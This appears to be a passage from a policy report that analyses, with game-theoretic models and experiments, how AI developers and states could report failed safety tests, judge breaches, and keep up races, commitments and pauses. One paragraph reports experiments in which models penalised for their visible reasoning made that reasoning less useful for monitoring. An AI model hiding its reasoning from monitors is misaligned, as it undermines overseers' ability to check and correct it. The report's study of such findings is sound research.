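A developer usually knows about a botched test before its rivals do. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a party in this position will come forward. Let *p* be the chance that others discover a concealed failure, *s* the penalty if they do and *r* the penalty after a voluntary report. The party reports if

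*r* ≤ *ps*.

With a 30 per cent chance of discovery and a penalty of 10 for concealment, keeping quiet costs 3 on average, so the penalty after reporting must stay below 3. (At exactly 3 the developer has no reason to prefer either choice.)

Setting the penalty for a reported failure just below 3 barely weakens the incentive to take care, because the expected penalty for a failure is about 3 either way. But the other parties now learn of every such failure instead of three in ten, and the developer can retest or withdraw the model. The other parties also no longer need to investigate a developer that has confessed. They must keep investigating those that report nothing, since otherwise concealment would go unpunished. If these investigations sometimes find failures that never happened, every developer punished for concealment will be innocent, because those that did fail have confessed.

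The reported penalty also needs a lower limit if developers can present breaches as errors. Suppose a company gains 2 by cancelling a test. If it can call this an accident and pay a penalty of 1, it still gains 1 overall. The reported penalty therefore has to be between 2 and 3. If the gain were above 3, no reported penalty would deter the breach, because the company would benefit even without confessing. The other developers would have to raise the chance of discovery or the penalty for concealment.

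Environmental law in the United States applies a version of this idea. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a penalty has two parts, one based on what the company gained by breaking the rules and the other on the gravity of the violation. The agency can waive all of the gravity part if the company meets nine conditions, but it may still collect the gain (EPA, 2021). The conditions include disclosing the violation in writing within 21 days of discovery and having found it through a systematic audit or compliance system. If the company meets every condition except systematic discovery, the waiver falls to 75 per cent.

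Suppose the penalty of 10 in the example consists of a gain of 2 and a gravity part of 8. The developer expects to lose 3 by keeping quiet. With the full waiver, reporting costs 2, so it comes forward. With the 75 per cent waiver, reporting costs 4, so it keeps quiet. A large discount can therefore fail to encourage disclosure when discovery is unlikely.

Rivals may also react to the news. Let *L* be what a developer loses when they stop cooperating with it, and suppose they react in the same way whether it confesses or they catch it. It then reports only if

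*r* + *L* ≤ *p*(*s* + *L*), or equivalently *r* ≤ *ps* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

In the earlier example of a two-round suspension among three developers, the loss was about 3.5. If the penalty for a reported failure is 2, the developer loses 5.5 in total by reporting and expects to lose 0.3 × 13.5 = 4.05 by concealing. It therefore conceals the failure, although it would have reported it if rivals had not reacted. To make it report, the others would have to cut the penalty for a reported failure to 0.55, which is low enough to invite false excuses. If the loss from the suspension, *L*, is above 4.3, even a full waiver isn't enough. The others would do better to react less strongly to a reported failure. If they halved their reaction, the developer would lose 3.75 by reporting and would therefore report.

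*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) similarly notes that reporting AI incidents can damage a developer's reputation. It suggests confidential reporting, as in aviation, but adds that holding anyone accountable would probably require some government intervention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) expects reporting systems to work better when the parties share an interest in reporting, or receive safe harbours (protection from penalties) or other incentives. A testing agreement could let a neutral body receive the details in confidence and publish only that a test failed and whether the developer had fixed the problem.

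Even well-chosen penalties won't lead developers to report every failure. Kaplow and Shavell mention that parties may underestimate the chance of discovery or not realise that they have done anything wrong. Others may know that their case is unusually hard to detect. A developer that thinks its chance of discovery is 10 per cent will not report if doing so costs more than 1, even if the industry average is 30 per cent.

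### Telling an error from a breach

A confession doesn't prove that a failure was an accident. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, everyone who commits the harmful act, whatever their motive, reports it because reporting is cheaper. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems, separates evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why. This distinction is just as useful for companies, since a log may prove that an auditor received the wrong model without showing whether anyone intended it.

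Timing is one clue to whether an error was deliberate, because accidents should not follow the developer's interests too closely. Suppose 25 per cent of a developer's tests were due when a rival was close to launching, and the developer missed four tests, all of them in that period. If the misses were random, the chance of this would be about 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence that competition contributed to the misses, but not that managers ordered them, since hurried engineers also make more mistakes.

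Repeated errors on the low side can also suggest shaving, even if every result is above the limit of 90 hours. A developer that averages 100 hours should measure above 100 about half the time, so the chance of ten consecutive results below 100 is less than one in a thousand.

Documents can be more convincing than patterns of errors, especially documents written before anyone knew the test's result. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends specifying the questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, and checking that the tested model is the one the company deploys. An email cancelling a test the day after a rival announced a launch would be hard to explain as an accident. But auditors can't easily be sure that a company has given them every relevant document, so failing to find such an email doesn't show whether a breach was deliberate.

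If it remains unclear whether missed tests are deliberate, the developers can agree in advance on how many will count as a breach. Suppose they accept a 5 per cent rate of accidental misses and treat three or more misses in ten tests as a breach. A compliant developer would be found in breach in 1.2 per cent of ten-test periods, one that misses a fifth of its tests in 32 per cent, and one that misses half in 95 per cent. With six compliant developers, the chance that at least one is wrongly found in breach in a given period is 6.7 per cent.

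Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, studied a similar problem, in which society can see that an offence occurred but can't tell whether it was deliberate. His examples include a driver with yesterday's date on a parking permit and a taxpayer who claims to have forgotten some income. If the situation occurs only once, society has to choose between punishing innocent people and letting deliberate offenders escape. If it recurs indefinitely, society can be lenient towards people with reasonable records and punish a new offence only when the person's past frequency of offences exceeds

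α + √(2*k*α(1 − α) ln ln *t* / *t*),

where α is the accident rate, *t* is the number of past rounds and *k* is any number above 1. With an accident rate of 5 per cent and *k* just above 1, the limit is about 12.2 per cent after 20 tests, 8.8 per cent after 100 and 6.4 per cent after 1,000.

The margin has to shrink, but not too quickly. If the limit stayed at 10 per cent for ever, a developer could deliberately skip an extra 4 per cent of its tests and almost certainly face only a finite number of punishments. With no margin, a developer that never skipped on purpose would be punished repeatedly. Unlike the permanent punishment proposed by Capitaine and colleagues, Rubinstein's punishment applies only to new offences committed while the record is bad, so a developer can recover its standing.

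His result depends on players who care only about their average payoff over an infinite future. No finite number of breaches changes that average. A rule based on long records may therefore have no influence on a company that expects the next two models to decide the race.

A shorter record may be enough when the same error recurs. If a developer reports a fault in its version labels, doesn't fix it and then sends the auditor another wrong model, it may not have intended the second error, but it chose to risk it. Its rivals can reasonably treat the failure to correct the fault as a breach. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a procedure for AI research in which the organisation must address any adverse finding, restrictions last until someone verifies the remedy or an appeal changes them, and staff are protected from retaliation. A testing agreement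 could likewise require a developer to repair a fault immediately, while the others are still investigating its intentions.

### Leniency, harshness and concealment

One objection to forgiving errors is that developers will soon treat the tolerated failure rate as the standard. This happened in the testing-hours example because the developer could adjust its conduct to the limit and each review was independent of the others. Forgiveness does much less damage if auditors can see how much care the developer took, or if they judge its record over many tests. Under the negligence rule, for instance, careful developers pay nothing for their errors and still have a reason to remain careful.

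The usual objection to harsh penalties, that they make companies hide their failures, holds if the developer knows more than its rivals and they are unlikely to find out. If they were certain to find out, the developer would gain nothing by hiding a failure. The effect also depends on how far the penalty for concealment exceeds the penalty for a reported failure. Raising only the penalty for concealment makes a developer more willing to report, while raising only the penalty for reported failures makes it less willing.

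Raising both penalties in proportion would leave the developer's choice unchanged if the chance of discovery were fixed, but the developer may be able to reduce that chance. Suppose it can spend 1 on hiding a failure and cut the chance of discovery from 30 to 15 per cent. With penalties of 2 for a reported failure and 10 for a concealed one, hiding costs 2.5 on average, so the developer reports. If both penalties triple, reporting costs 6 and hiding costs 5.5 on average, so it hides the failure. A developer can also avoid discovery by no longer looking for its own mistakes, which is a good reason to give larger penalty discounts to companies that search systematically, as the EPA does.

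AI training offers a loose parallel. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising models for what they wrote in their visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. These experiments were on models, so they don't show how companies respond to penalties.

Under the accord alone, *r* and *s* are both zero. A developer that fears its rivals' reaction then loses *L* for certain if it reports a failure, but only *pL* on average if it doesn't. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, it has a reason to report only if the other signatories would react less than 30 per cent as strongly to a failure it reports as to one they discover themselves.

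## Formal models of AI races and pauses

The discussion of penalties and punishments so far took the developers' payoffs as given. In a race, those payoffs depend on who finishes first, how long a safety test takes and how likely an untested model is to cause a disaster. Five papers model this for AI. Three cover developers that can cut corners, and two cover agreements between states.

### A race with a safe lane and a fast lane

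The basic model comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers race to dominate a field of AI by completing a fixed number of steps. In each round, each developer chooses either SAFE, which has a cost and advances it one step, or UNSAFE, which has no cost and advances it *s* steps (*s* > 1). They also share a small income each round, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a much larger prize, which they split if they tie.

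If others discover that a developer is unsafe, it earns nothing in that round. An unsafe developer may also suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of disaster is *p* for a developer that is always unsafe and *p*/2 for one that is unsafe half the time.

Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe (tit-for-tat). The population has 100 developers, who race in pairs and tend to copy the strategies of those that earn more.

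When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. The table gives each developer's approximate payoff per round for *s* = 1.5, as a multiple of the prize divided by the number of steps:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| The developer is unsafe | 1.5(1 − *p*) | 0.75(1 − *p*) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 0.5 is more than 0.75(1 − *p*), which means that *p* is above 33 per cent. But copying leads the population towards safety only if *p* is above 78 per cent. For any speed, the two thresholds are

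*p* > 1 − 1/*s* and *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because developers there would be better off safe and end up unsafe. The payoffs show that the zone contains both of the games from the beginning of this report:

| Chance of disaster | Better for both developers | Type of game | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both unsafe | No dilemma | Unsafe |
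| 33% to 67% | Both safe | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 67% to 78% | Both safe | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Both safe | Stag hunt | Safe |

In the third row, "both safe" is a strict equilibrium, so it survives small chances of error. But "both unsafe" survives larger ones, so "both safe" loses in the long run, as mutual restraint did in the forum comment's game.

Adding developers makes the problem worse by raising the second threshold, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which then wins. With *N* developers, the threshold is 1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*N*. It rises to 88 per cent for three developers and 95 per cent for six.

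"Better" here means better for the developers. The payoffs don't include harm to the public, so the first row doesn't show that society should accept a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The thresholds for short races stay the same in an extension where a disaster also destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings.

Monitoring doesn't change them either, because a developer that is caught loses one round's income but keeps its chance of the prize. Retaliation is just as ineffective. A conditionally safe developer matches an unsafe rival's speed from the second round onwards, but by then it is half a step behind, and the rival takes the whole prize. A short race has no later rounds that matter, so a developer that skips a test can't be punished in them as it was in the repeated games discussed earlier.

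In a very long race, income earned during the race outweighs the prize, and monitoring and retaliation both start to help safe developers prevail. Suppose safety costs 1 per round and the developers share an income of 4. If unsafe developers are never detected, conditionally safe developers prevail over them when the chance of disaster is above 25 per cent, while unconditionally safe developers do so only when it is above 64 per cent. If others detect an unsafe developer in half of all rounds, unconditionally safe developers prevail whatever the chance of disaster.

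Whether a testing agreement can rely on retaliation therefore depends on whether its members think they are in a short race or a long one, and they may disagree about which it is.

### What a mistake does in the race

Han and colleagues model errors only in how developers learn. A developer sometimes copies a less successful rival or tries a strategy at random. But it always carries out its chosen strategy perfectly, and nobody accuses a safe developer of being unsafe.

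In the simplest kind of implementation error, a developer intends to be safe but is unsafe for the whole race, perhaps because its safety team never notices that its tests don't work. Under the model's rules, if a rival makes this error with probability *e*, staying safe is the better choice in a short race only if *e* is below a limit. The limit is 18 per cent when the chance of disaster is 70 per cent, 40 per cent when it is 75 per cent and 82 per cent when it is 90 per cent.

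Smaller implementation errors can benefit the developer that makes them. Suppose the race has 100 steps and a safe developer accidentally skips its safety work in two rounds. It gains an extra half step each time, finishes in 99 rounds instead of 100, and wins the entire prize. Its chance of disaster is only about a fiftieth of what an always-unsafe developer would face.

A developer could also do the same on purpose. If it is safe for 97 rounds and unsafe for the last two, it beats even a conditionally safe rival, which has only one round to retaliate. So "both safe" is an equilibrium above 67 per cent only because the three strategies leave out occasional cheating. Once they include it, a developer does better by cheating occasionally, even if constant cheating would make disaster certain.

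Errors are especially damaging when both developers are conditionally safe. Suppose each accidentally skips its safety work in 5 per cent of the rounds in which it means to do it. If both are otherwise always safe, each is unsafe 5 per cent of the time and, at a *p* of 70 per cent, has a 3.5 per cent chance of disaster. If both are conditionally safe, they copy each other's errors, as the tit-for-tat players did earlier, so they are unsafe for about three-quarters of the race and each has a roughly 50 per cent chance of disaster. Conditional safety also doesn't deter cheating in a short race.

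### Commitments with punishment

Copying a rival's behaviour is no use in a short race, so *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who can slow an unsafe rival down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or the media or by refusing to work with it. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher. If punishment slows both sides by the same amount and is strong enough to stop the race altogether, safe developers who punish prevail throughout the dilemma zone. But punishment also suppresses unsafe development where the chance of disaster is low and the developers' own payoffs make speed worth the risk.

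Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, try to avoid this side effect. Before a race, each developer can offer to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both offer, and only a developer that has committed can be punished for being unsafe. There are five strategies, to which the table gives descriptive names:

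| Strategy | Offers to commit | If both commit | If there is no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe, and punishes a cheat | Unsafe |
| Non-punisher | Yes | Safe, but never punishes | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open racer | No | – | Unsafe |
| Independent | No | – | Safe |

In simulations of a short race with *s* = 1.5, open racers prevail when the chance of disaster is low, enforcers when it is moderate and independents when it is high. Commitments help most in the dilemma zone. At a 60 per cent chance of disaster, they reduce unsafe behaviour for most combinations of how much a punishment sets back the cheat and how much it sets back the punisher. At 75 and 90 per cent, developers mostly act safely with or without commitments.

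The payoffs explain why commitments work. An enforcer that meets an open racer is also unsafe, so it does no worse than another open racer would. When two enforcers meet, both are safe and each gets 0.5 instead of 0.75(1 − *p*). If *p* is above 33 per cent, and leaving aside the small cost of making a commitment, offering to commit is never worse than racing openly and is better whenever the other side might accept. A developer that is safe regardless of its rival risks losing everything, but one that commits only if its rival does too takes that risk only when the rival cheats.

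Punishment is needed to deal with cheats. In the favourable case, it slows a cheat from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5 and the enforcer from 1 to 0.7, so the enforcer wins. If punishing brings the enforcer to a complete stop, the cheat wins but takes about 198 rounds instead of 67, so it gains nothing by cheating. The enforcer still loses the prize, however, and some cheats may survive in the population. Punishment by an outside institution produces similar results, but there is less improvement in the dilemma zone if it slows cheats by only 0.5 steps per round.

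The White House accord lists committed developers but has no punishment, so under the model it is unlikely to work as it stands. The model also supports not punishing companies that never signed, but this assumes that their risks fall mainly on themselves.

This model has only two developers in each race. It includes neither implementation errors nor false accusations, and its rules would treat them very differently. Suppose an enforcer accidentally advances 1.5 steps in one round while its partner advances 1. The partner punishes it in the next round, so the enforcer stands still while the partner advances 0.7. Over the two rounds, the enforcer has advanced 1.5 steps and its partner 1.7. The punishment removes slightly more than the accidental gain, which seems about right.

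If the partner wrongly believes that the developer slipped, the innocent developer advances 1 step in the two rounds and its accuser advances 1.7. Two such false alarms in a 100-step race would give the accuser the whole prize. A developer would therefore have a strong reason to accuse its partner of violations that never happened, so an agreement with this kind of punishment would need an independent body to decide who had broken it.

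A developer could settle a real slip by apologizing, without its partner having to slow down. It would admit that it had gained half a step and hold back by the same amount in the next round. It would have to give up at least the full half-step, because giving up less would encourage deliberate slips, as too low a penalty for reported failures does. Like the contrite rule, an apology can't settle a false accusation.

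### Two states and one chance to defect

States face a similar problem, but no institution has authority over them. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prove to other countries how the chips had been used. States could use these chips to verify each other's compliance with agreed safety rules. To see whether such an agreement would last, Aarne and Petrie model two rival states or blocs, each of which can comply or secretly defect.

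If both comply, each gets 1. If one defects, the other abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out, and an unrestricted race follows. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, which is worth 0 to both. Otherwise, one side wins and gets *U*, and the loser gets 0. The state that defected first wins with probability *w*, which depends on how much of a lead it builds up before the other notices. Complying is the better choice if

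*U*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that victory might be worth at most 1.5 times as much as the current balance of power, and that the chance of catastrophe might be at least 10 per cent. Complying is then better unless the first to defect has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. They think that verification could detect a defection quickly enough to prevent such a large advantage. If *d* is above 1 − 1/*U*, which is 33 per cent in this example, defection doesn't pay even for a state that is certain to win the race. (They print this threshold as 1/*U*, which doesn't follow from their inequality.)

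The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If victory is worth twice as much as the balance of power and the chance of catastrophe stays at 10 per cent, a 56 per cent chance of winning is enough to make defection worthwhile.

The model treats defection as all or nothing and assumes that any detected defection ends the agreement. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that real conduct ranges from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. They say that how well states handle the cases in between may matter a great deal in practice, but that including them would probably not overturn the relationships between *U*, *d* and *w*.

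One of their own examples provides a test. A state may report that some of its chips went missing in transit. This could be cover for a secret data centre, or the chips could really be lost. Suppose there is a probability *x* that an innocent violation of this kind eventually ends the agreement, and that each side then has an even chance of winning the race. With *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 10 per cent, the race is worth 0.675 to each. Complying is now worth less than 1, and the limit on *w* becomes a weighted average of 74 and 50 per cent:

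| Chance that an innocent violation ends the agreement | Highest chance of winning at which complying is still better |
|---|---|
| 0% | 74% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% |

The defence is right that a greater danger of catastrophe still makes complying more attractive and that a greater head start makes it less so. But the actual limit may be much lower than 74 per cent, so an agreement that looked safe could turn out to be unsafe.

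If any violation ends the agreement, an innocent violation can also give a state a reason to commit a deliberate one. For example, a state might discover that some of its chips are missing and expect its rival to find out within weeks. If the rival is certain to abandon the agreement, waiting is worth 0.675 to the state. Defecting immediately is worth 0.81 if it gives the state a 60 per cent chance of winning, so the state defects. It would prefer to stay in the agreement only if it put the chance of forgiveness at 42 per cent or more.

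According to Aarne and Petrie, recovery is possible in the model if the violation hasn't given one side too great an advantage. They suggest that a state that has broken the rules could accept more intrusive inspections for a time. This would work even better for a state that had only lost chips, since it would have less to hide. They also propose chips that need a regularly renewed licence to operate, so that other states could be sure missing chips were useless, whatever had happened to them.

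### A pause that gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two governments could keep up a pause in frontier AI development. One country is six months ahead of the other. Both stop improving their models' capabilities but continue safety research. Each can secretly restart capabilities work, and the other can respond only if it finds out in time.

If the follower cheats, the *response window* is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus any time the leader needs to restart. At the beginning of the pause, catching up takes 12 months, even though the follower is only six months behind, because the follower has less to learn from the leader as it closes the gap. In the calibration, ideas that spread from the leader account for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

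Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the later a follower cheats, the more computing power it has and the faster it catches up. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of pause and 5.7 months after two, even though neither country has broken the agreement and the gap between their models hasn't changed.

Each government's payoff depends on what both do:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
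|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the pause is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of *m* per month, so the chance that they find it within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*mt*). If they find it in time, the cheating country gets a payoff of 1.0, because the other country restarts and the race resumes. Otherwise the cheating country gets 3.2.

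Deterring cheating requires at least a 32 per cent chance of discovery. At that chance, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying. The required rate of discovery is 0.383/*t*, where *t* is the length of the window, so a shorter window requires a higher rate.

Monitoring at rate *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and pausing instead of racing raises it by 1.5. The countries will therefore accept a monitoring rate of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries per month. That rate is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below the critical window in month 18.9, and from then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than pausing raises it.

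That date moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the pause can be supported |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
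| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |

The 31.8-month figure comes from the pause's planned end at 36 months. After month 31.8, the leader will restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up, so the model no longer applies.

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, so none of these dates is a forecast. The payoffs above assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race and 10 per cent with a pause, but the scenario's own simulations give 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent with a 36-month pause. With the simulated figures, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheat get ahead than restart. Its threat to restart isn't credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous, and the pause can be supported only from month 6.1 to month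 10.4.

The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. But in the calibration, a leader that waited out the whole pause while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

The governments in this model can restart a national programme, which is very different from six companies auditing their next releases, but the idea of a response window still applies. A company that secretly skips a six-week audit gains about six weeks, and its rivals have to find out within that time to respond before the launch. If the payoffs were in the same proportions, monitoring would have to be eight times as intense as at the start of the 12-month window. Companies may find monitoring easier than governments do, since checking whether an auditor has started work is simpler than searching a country for a hidden data centre.

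### False findings during a pause

Gan's model assumes that every finding is true. Gan lists false findings among the omissions that could make agreement harder, and we can use the model's payoffs to estimate roughly how much harder. Suppose a false finding ends a compliant pause with probability *f* and leaves both countries racing, and that false findings are equally likely whether or not a country cheats. False findings then reduce the gains from complying and cheating by the same proportion, so deterrence takes as much monitoring as before. But the pause is worth less, so the countries will give up less to keep it. The critical window becomes 6.89/(1 − *f*) months.

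If *f* is 20 per cent, the window is 8.6 months and the pause can be supported until about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If *f* is above about 43 per cent, the pause can't be supported even at the start. More intensive monitoring may also produce more false findings, which would make the agreement more likely to break up.

They could reduce *f* by confirming each finding before they restart, but this takes time. A one-month delay brings the last date forward to month 14.8, so it is worthwhile only if it removes enough false findings. In this example, a one-month delay that cut *f* from 20 per cent to zero would gain nearly three months, while a two-month delay would lose about one.

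### Several developers and doubtful evidence

None of the five papers combines several developers, partial failures and unreliable evidence. The version of the race model with more than two developers comes closest, but its developers never make errors, and monitors detect either all the unsafe developers in a round or none. The other models have only two parties.

Each of these features changes the effect of the others. In the earlier example of false alarms, a larger group lost more of its agreement's value, and ignoring weaker signs of a breach preserved more of that value. Ignoring them could be dangerous in a short race, because each developer could then commit minor failures without consequence, and skipping two rounds out of 100 is enough to win.

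## Experiments with errors and rival behaviour

Laboratory experiments can partly test whether companies would overlook a rival's minor failure, since that depends on how people behave under competition. The experiment closest to the AI race models doesn't include errors by participants, and the experiments that do include them are not about AI, so neither kind answers the question alone.

### A race for a two-pound prize

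In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a version of the race model into a game for pairs of anonymous online participants. Each participant played a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, they chose between Safe development, which advanced them one step, and Unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and earned more points. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

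The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and participants who tied got 50 each.

A participant who chose Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. As in the race model, the risk was proportional to how often they chose Unsafe. For someone who always did, it was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the experiment. Only a participant who won or tied could suffer a setback. After every round, each participant saw what the other had chosen and who was ahead.

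The table compares what two participants could expect to earn in a race of average length with what people actually did from the second round onwards:

| Maximum risk | Points each, both always Safe | Points each, both always Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

At the two higher levels of risk, a pair that always chose Safe would have earned at least twice as much as a pair that never chose it. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

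Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

The researchers added the 10 per cent version later, because an updated model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. Unsafe choices were indeed more common in that version, but the versions ran in different months and drew on different populations. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the participants in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. Once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

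### How far unsafe choices spread

The more interesting results come from an exploratory analysis, which Fernández Domingos and Han designed after the registered predictions had failed. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the round before. The coefficient is 0.607 or 0.640, depending on whether the analysis takes account of a participant's own first choice. Raising *e* to the power of each coefficient converts it to an odds ratio:

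*e*^0.607 ≈ 1.83 and *e*^0.640 ≈ 1.90.

For participants who had just chosen Safe and were roughly level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of choosing Safe) were almost twice as high after an opponent chose Unsafe. A participant who otherwise had an even chance of choosing Unsafe would become about 65 per cent likely to do so.

The effect looks weaker in Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline. The odds ratio there is 1.33, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). A separate baseline prevents a generally reckless pair from looking like two people who provoke each other. But participants were paired at random, so a pair may have become reckless because one provoked the other early on, and the baseline would hide that. The true effect could plausibly lie between the two estimates.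 Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these are associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race, not just the previous round.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both participants chose Safe, each additional step behind was associated with 27 or 34 per cent higher odds of choosing Unsafe, and only the larger figure is statistically significant. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those in the lead more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that does not distinguish between these cases finds no significant effect of race position.

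The experiment's results show that unsafe conduct may be contagious. But every Unsafe choice was deliberate, and the opponent saw it accurately, so the results can't show whether participants would have forgiven an accident.

The rules would have penalised forgiveness. Suppose that in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, one participant chose Unsafe once by accident and was otherwise Safe. An opponent who kept choosing Safe would finish half a step behind and earn 8.6 points. One who replied with a single Unsafe choice would draw level and share the prize, which is worth 56 points after allowing for a 7 per cent risk of a setback.

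### The model fitted to the results

Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population whose members imitate one another, as in the earlier race models. They kept the basic model's three strategies (always Safe, always Unsafe and conditionally Safe). They also added a fourth, which starts Unsafe and then copies its opponent's last choice, because many participants seemed to behave this way.

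Because of that copier, "always Safe" is never an equilibrium in the model. Like the occasional cheat in the earlier race model, the copier takes little risk to beat an opponent who is always Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, it has a 10 per cent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for someone who is always Safe.

At maximum risks of 10 and 60 per cent, every equilibrium consists of unsafe play. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both participants to start Safe and then copy each other, but this depends on an odd rule that the loser faces no risk. Against an opponent who is always Unsafe, a copier that starts Safe stays half a step behind for the whole race and so avoids the risk by losing. It keeps 16.6 points, whereas a participant who matched the opponent from the start could expect 6.8. In reality, a developer that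 finishes second can still cause an accident with an untested model.

The model reproduces the broad pattern of choices, but the best fit requires a lot of randomness. When a simulated player compares its strategy with one that earns 50 points more, it switches only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it chose at random. With so much randomness and only three versions of the experiment to match, the fit is weak evidence that participants reasoned this way.

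### What people do when they know errors happen

Forgiveness is easier to study in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without a final prize, because an early loss doesn't decide the outcome. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play this kind of game in a laboratory at Harvard. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. After every round, the game had a seven in eight chance of continuing, so it lasted about eight rounds on average. Each player was then matched with a new partner.

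In most sessions, a computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they couldn't tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. In an eight-round game, a partner who always meant to cooperate had a 66 per cent chance of defecting by accident at least once, so a player who never forgave a defection would have stopped cooperating with most such partners.

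When cooperating gave the partner 8 points, Fudenberg and colleagues also ran sessions with fewer errors and with none. The table covers the last four games of each session:

| Chance of an error | Players | Overall cooperation | Cooperated straight after a partner's first defection | Resumed cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 58 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
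| 1 in 8 | 90 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were more lenient when they knew that errors happened. Many said afterwards that they had attributed a partner's first defection to chance. Cooperation was as common at an error rate of one in sixteen as it was without errors. It fell at one in eight, even though players remained more lenient than in the error-free sessions.

Players were also more lenient when they had more to gain from cooperation. When cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, so little that "always defect" was the only equilibrium, players cooperated after a first defection 17 per cent of the time. In the other sessions with the same error rate, they did so 63 to 67 per cent of the time. If AI developers behave similarly, members of an agreement with little shared benefit will comply less to begin with and be less patient after a missed test.

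In the sessions with 8 points at stake and an error rate of one in eight, the lenient rule of defecting only after two defections in a row earned 29.7 points per game against the mix of strategies people used, while never cooperating earned 21.0. The analysis showed no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, the rule that does well in some evolutionary models. Players could have done slightly better by defecting once at the start and then following the lenient rule, but hardly anyone seems to have tried it. A company with staff paid to look for ways to exploit an agreement might well find this strategy.

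Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, repeated the experiment with intentions visible and found more cooperation. Most people responded only to what their partner had meant to do, but some punished accidental defections when the returns to cooperation were low. When the returns were high, some forgave attempted defections that happened to turn out well. Evidence that a missed audit was an accident should therefore help to calm rivals, but it may not help enough if the agreement is barely worth keeping.

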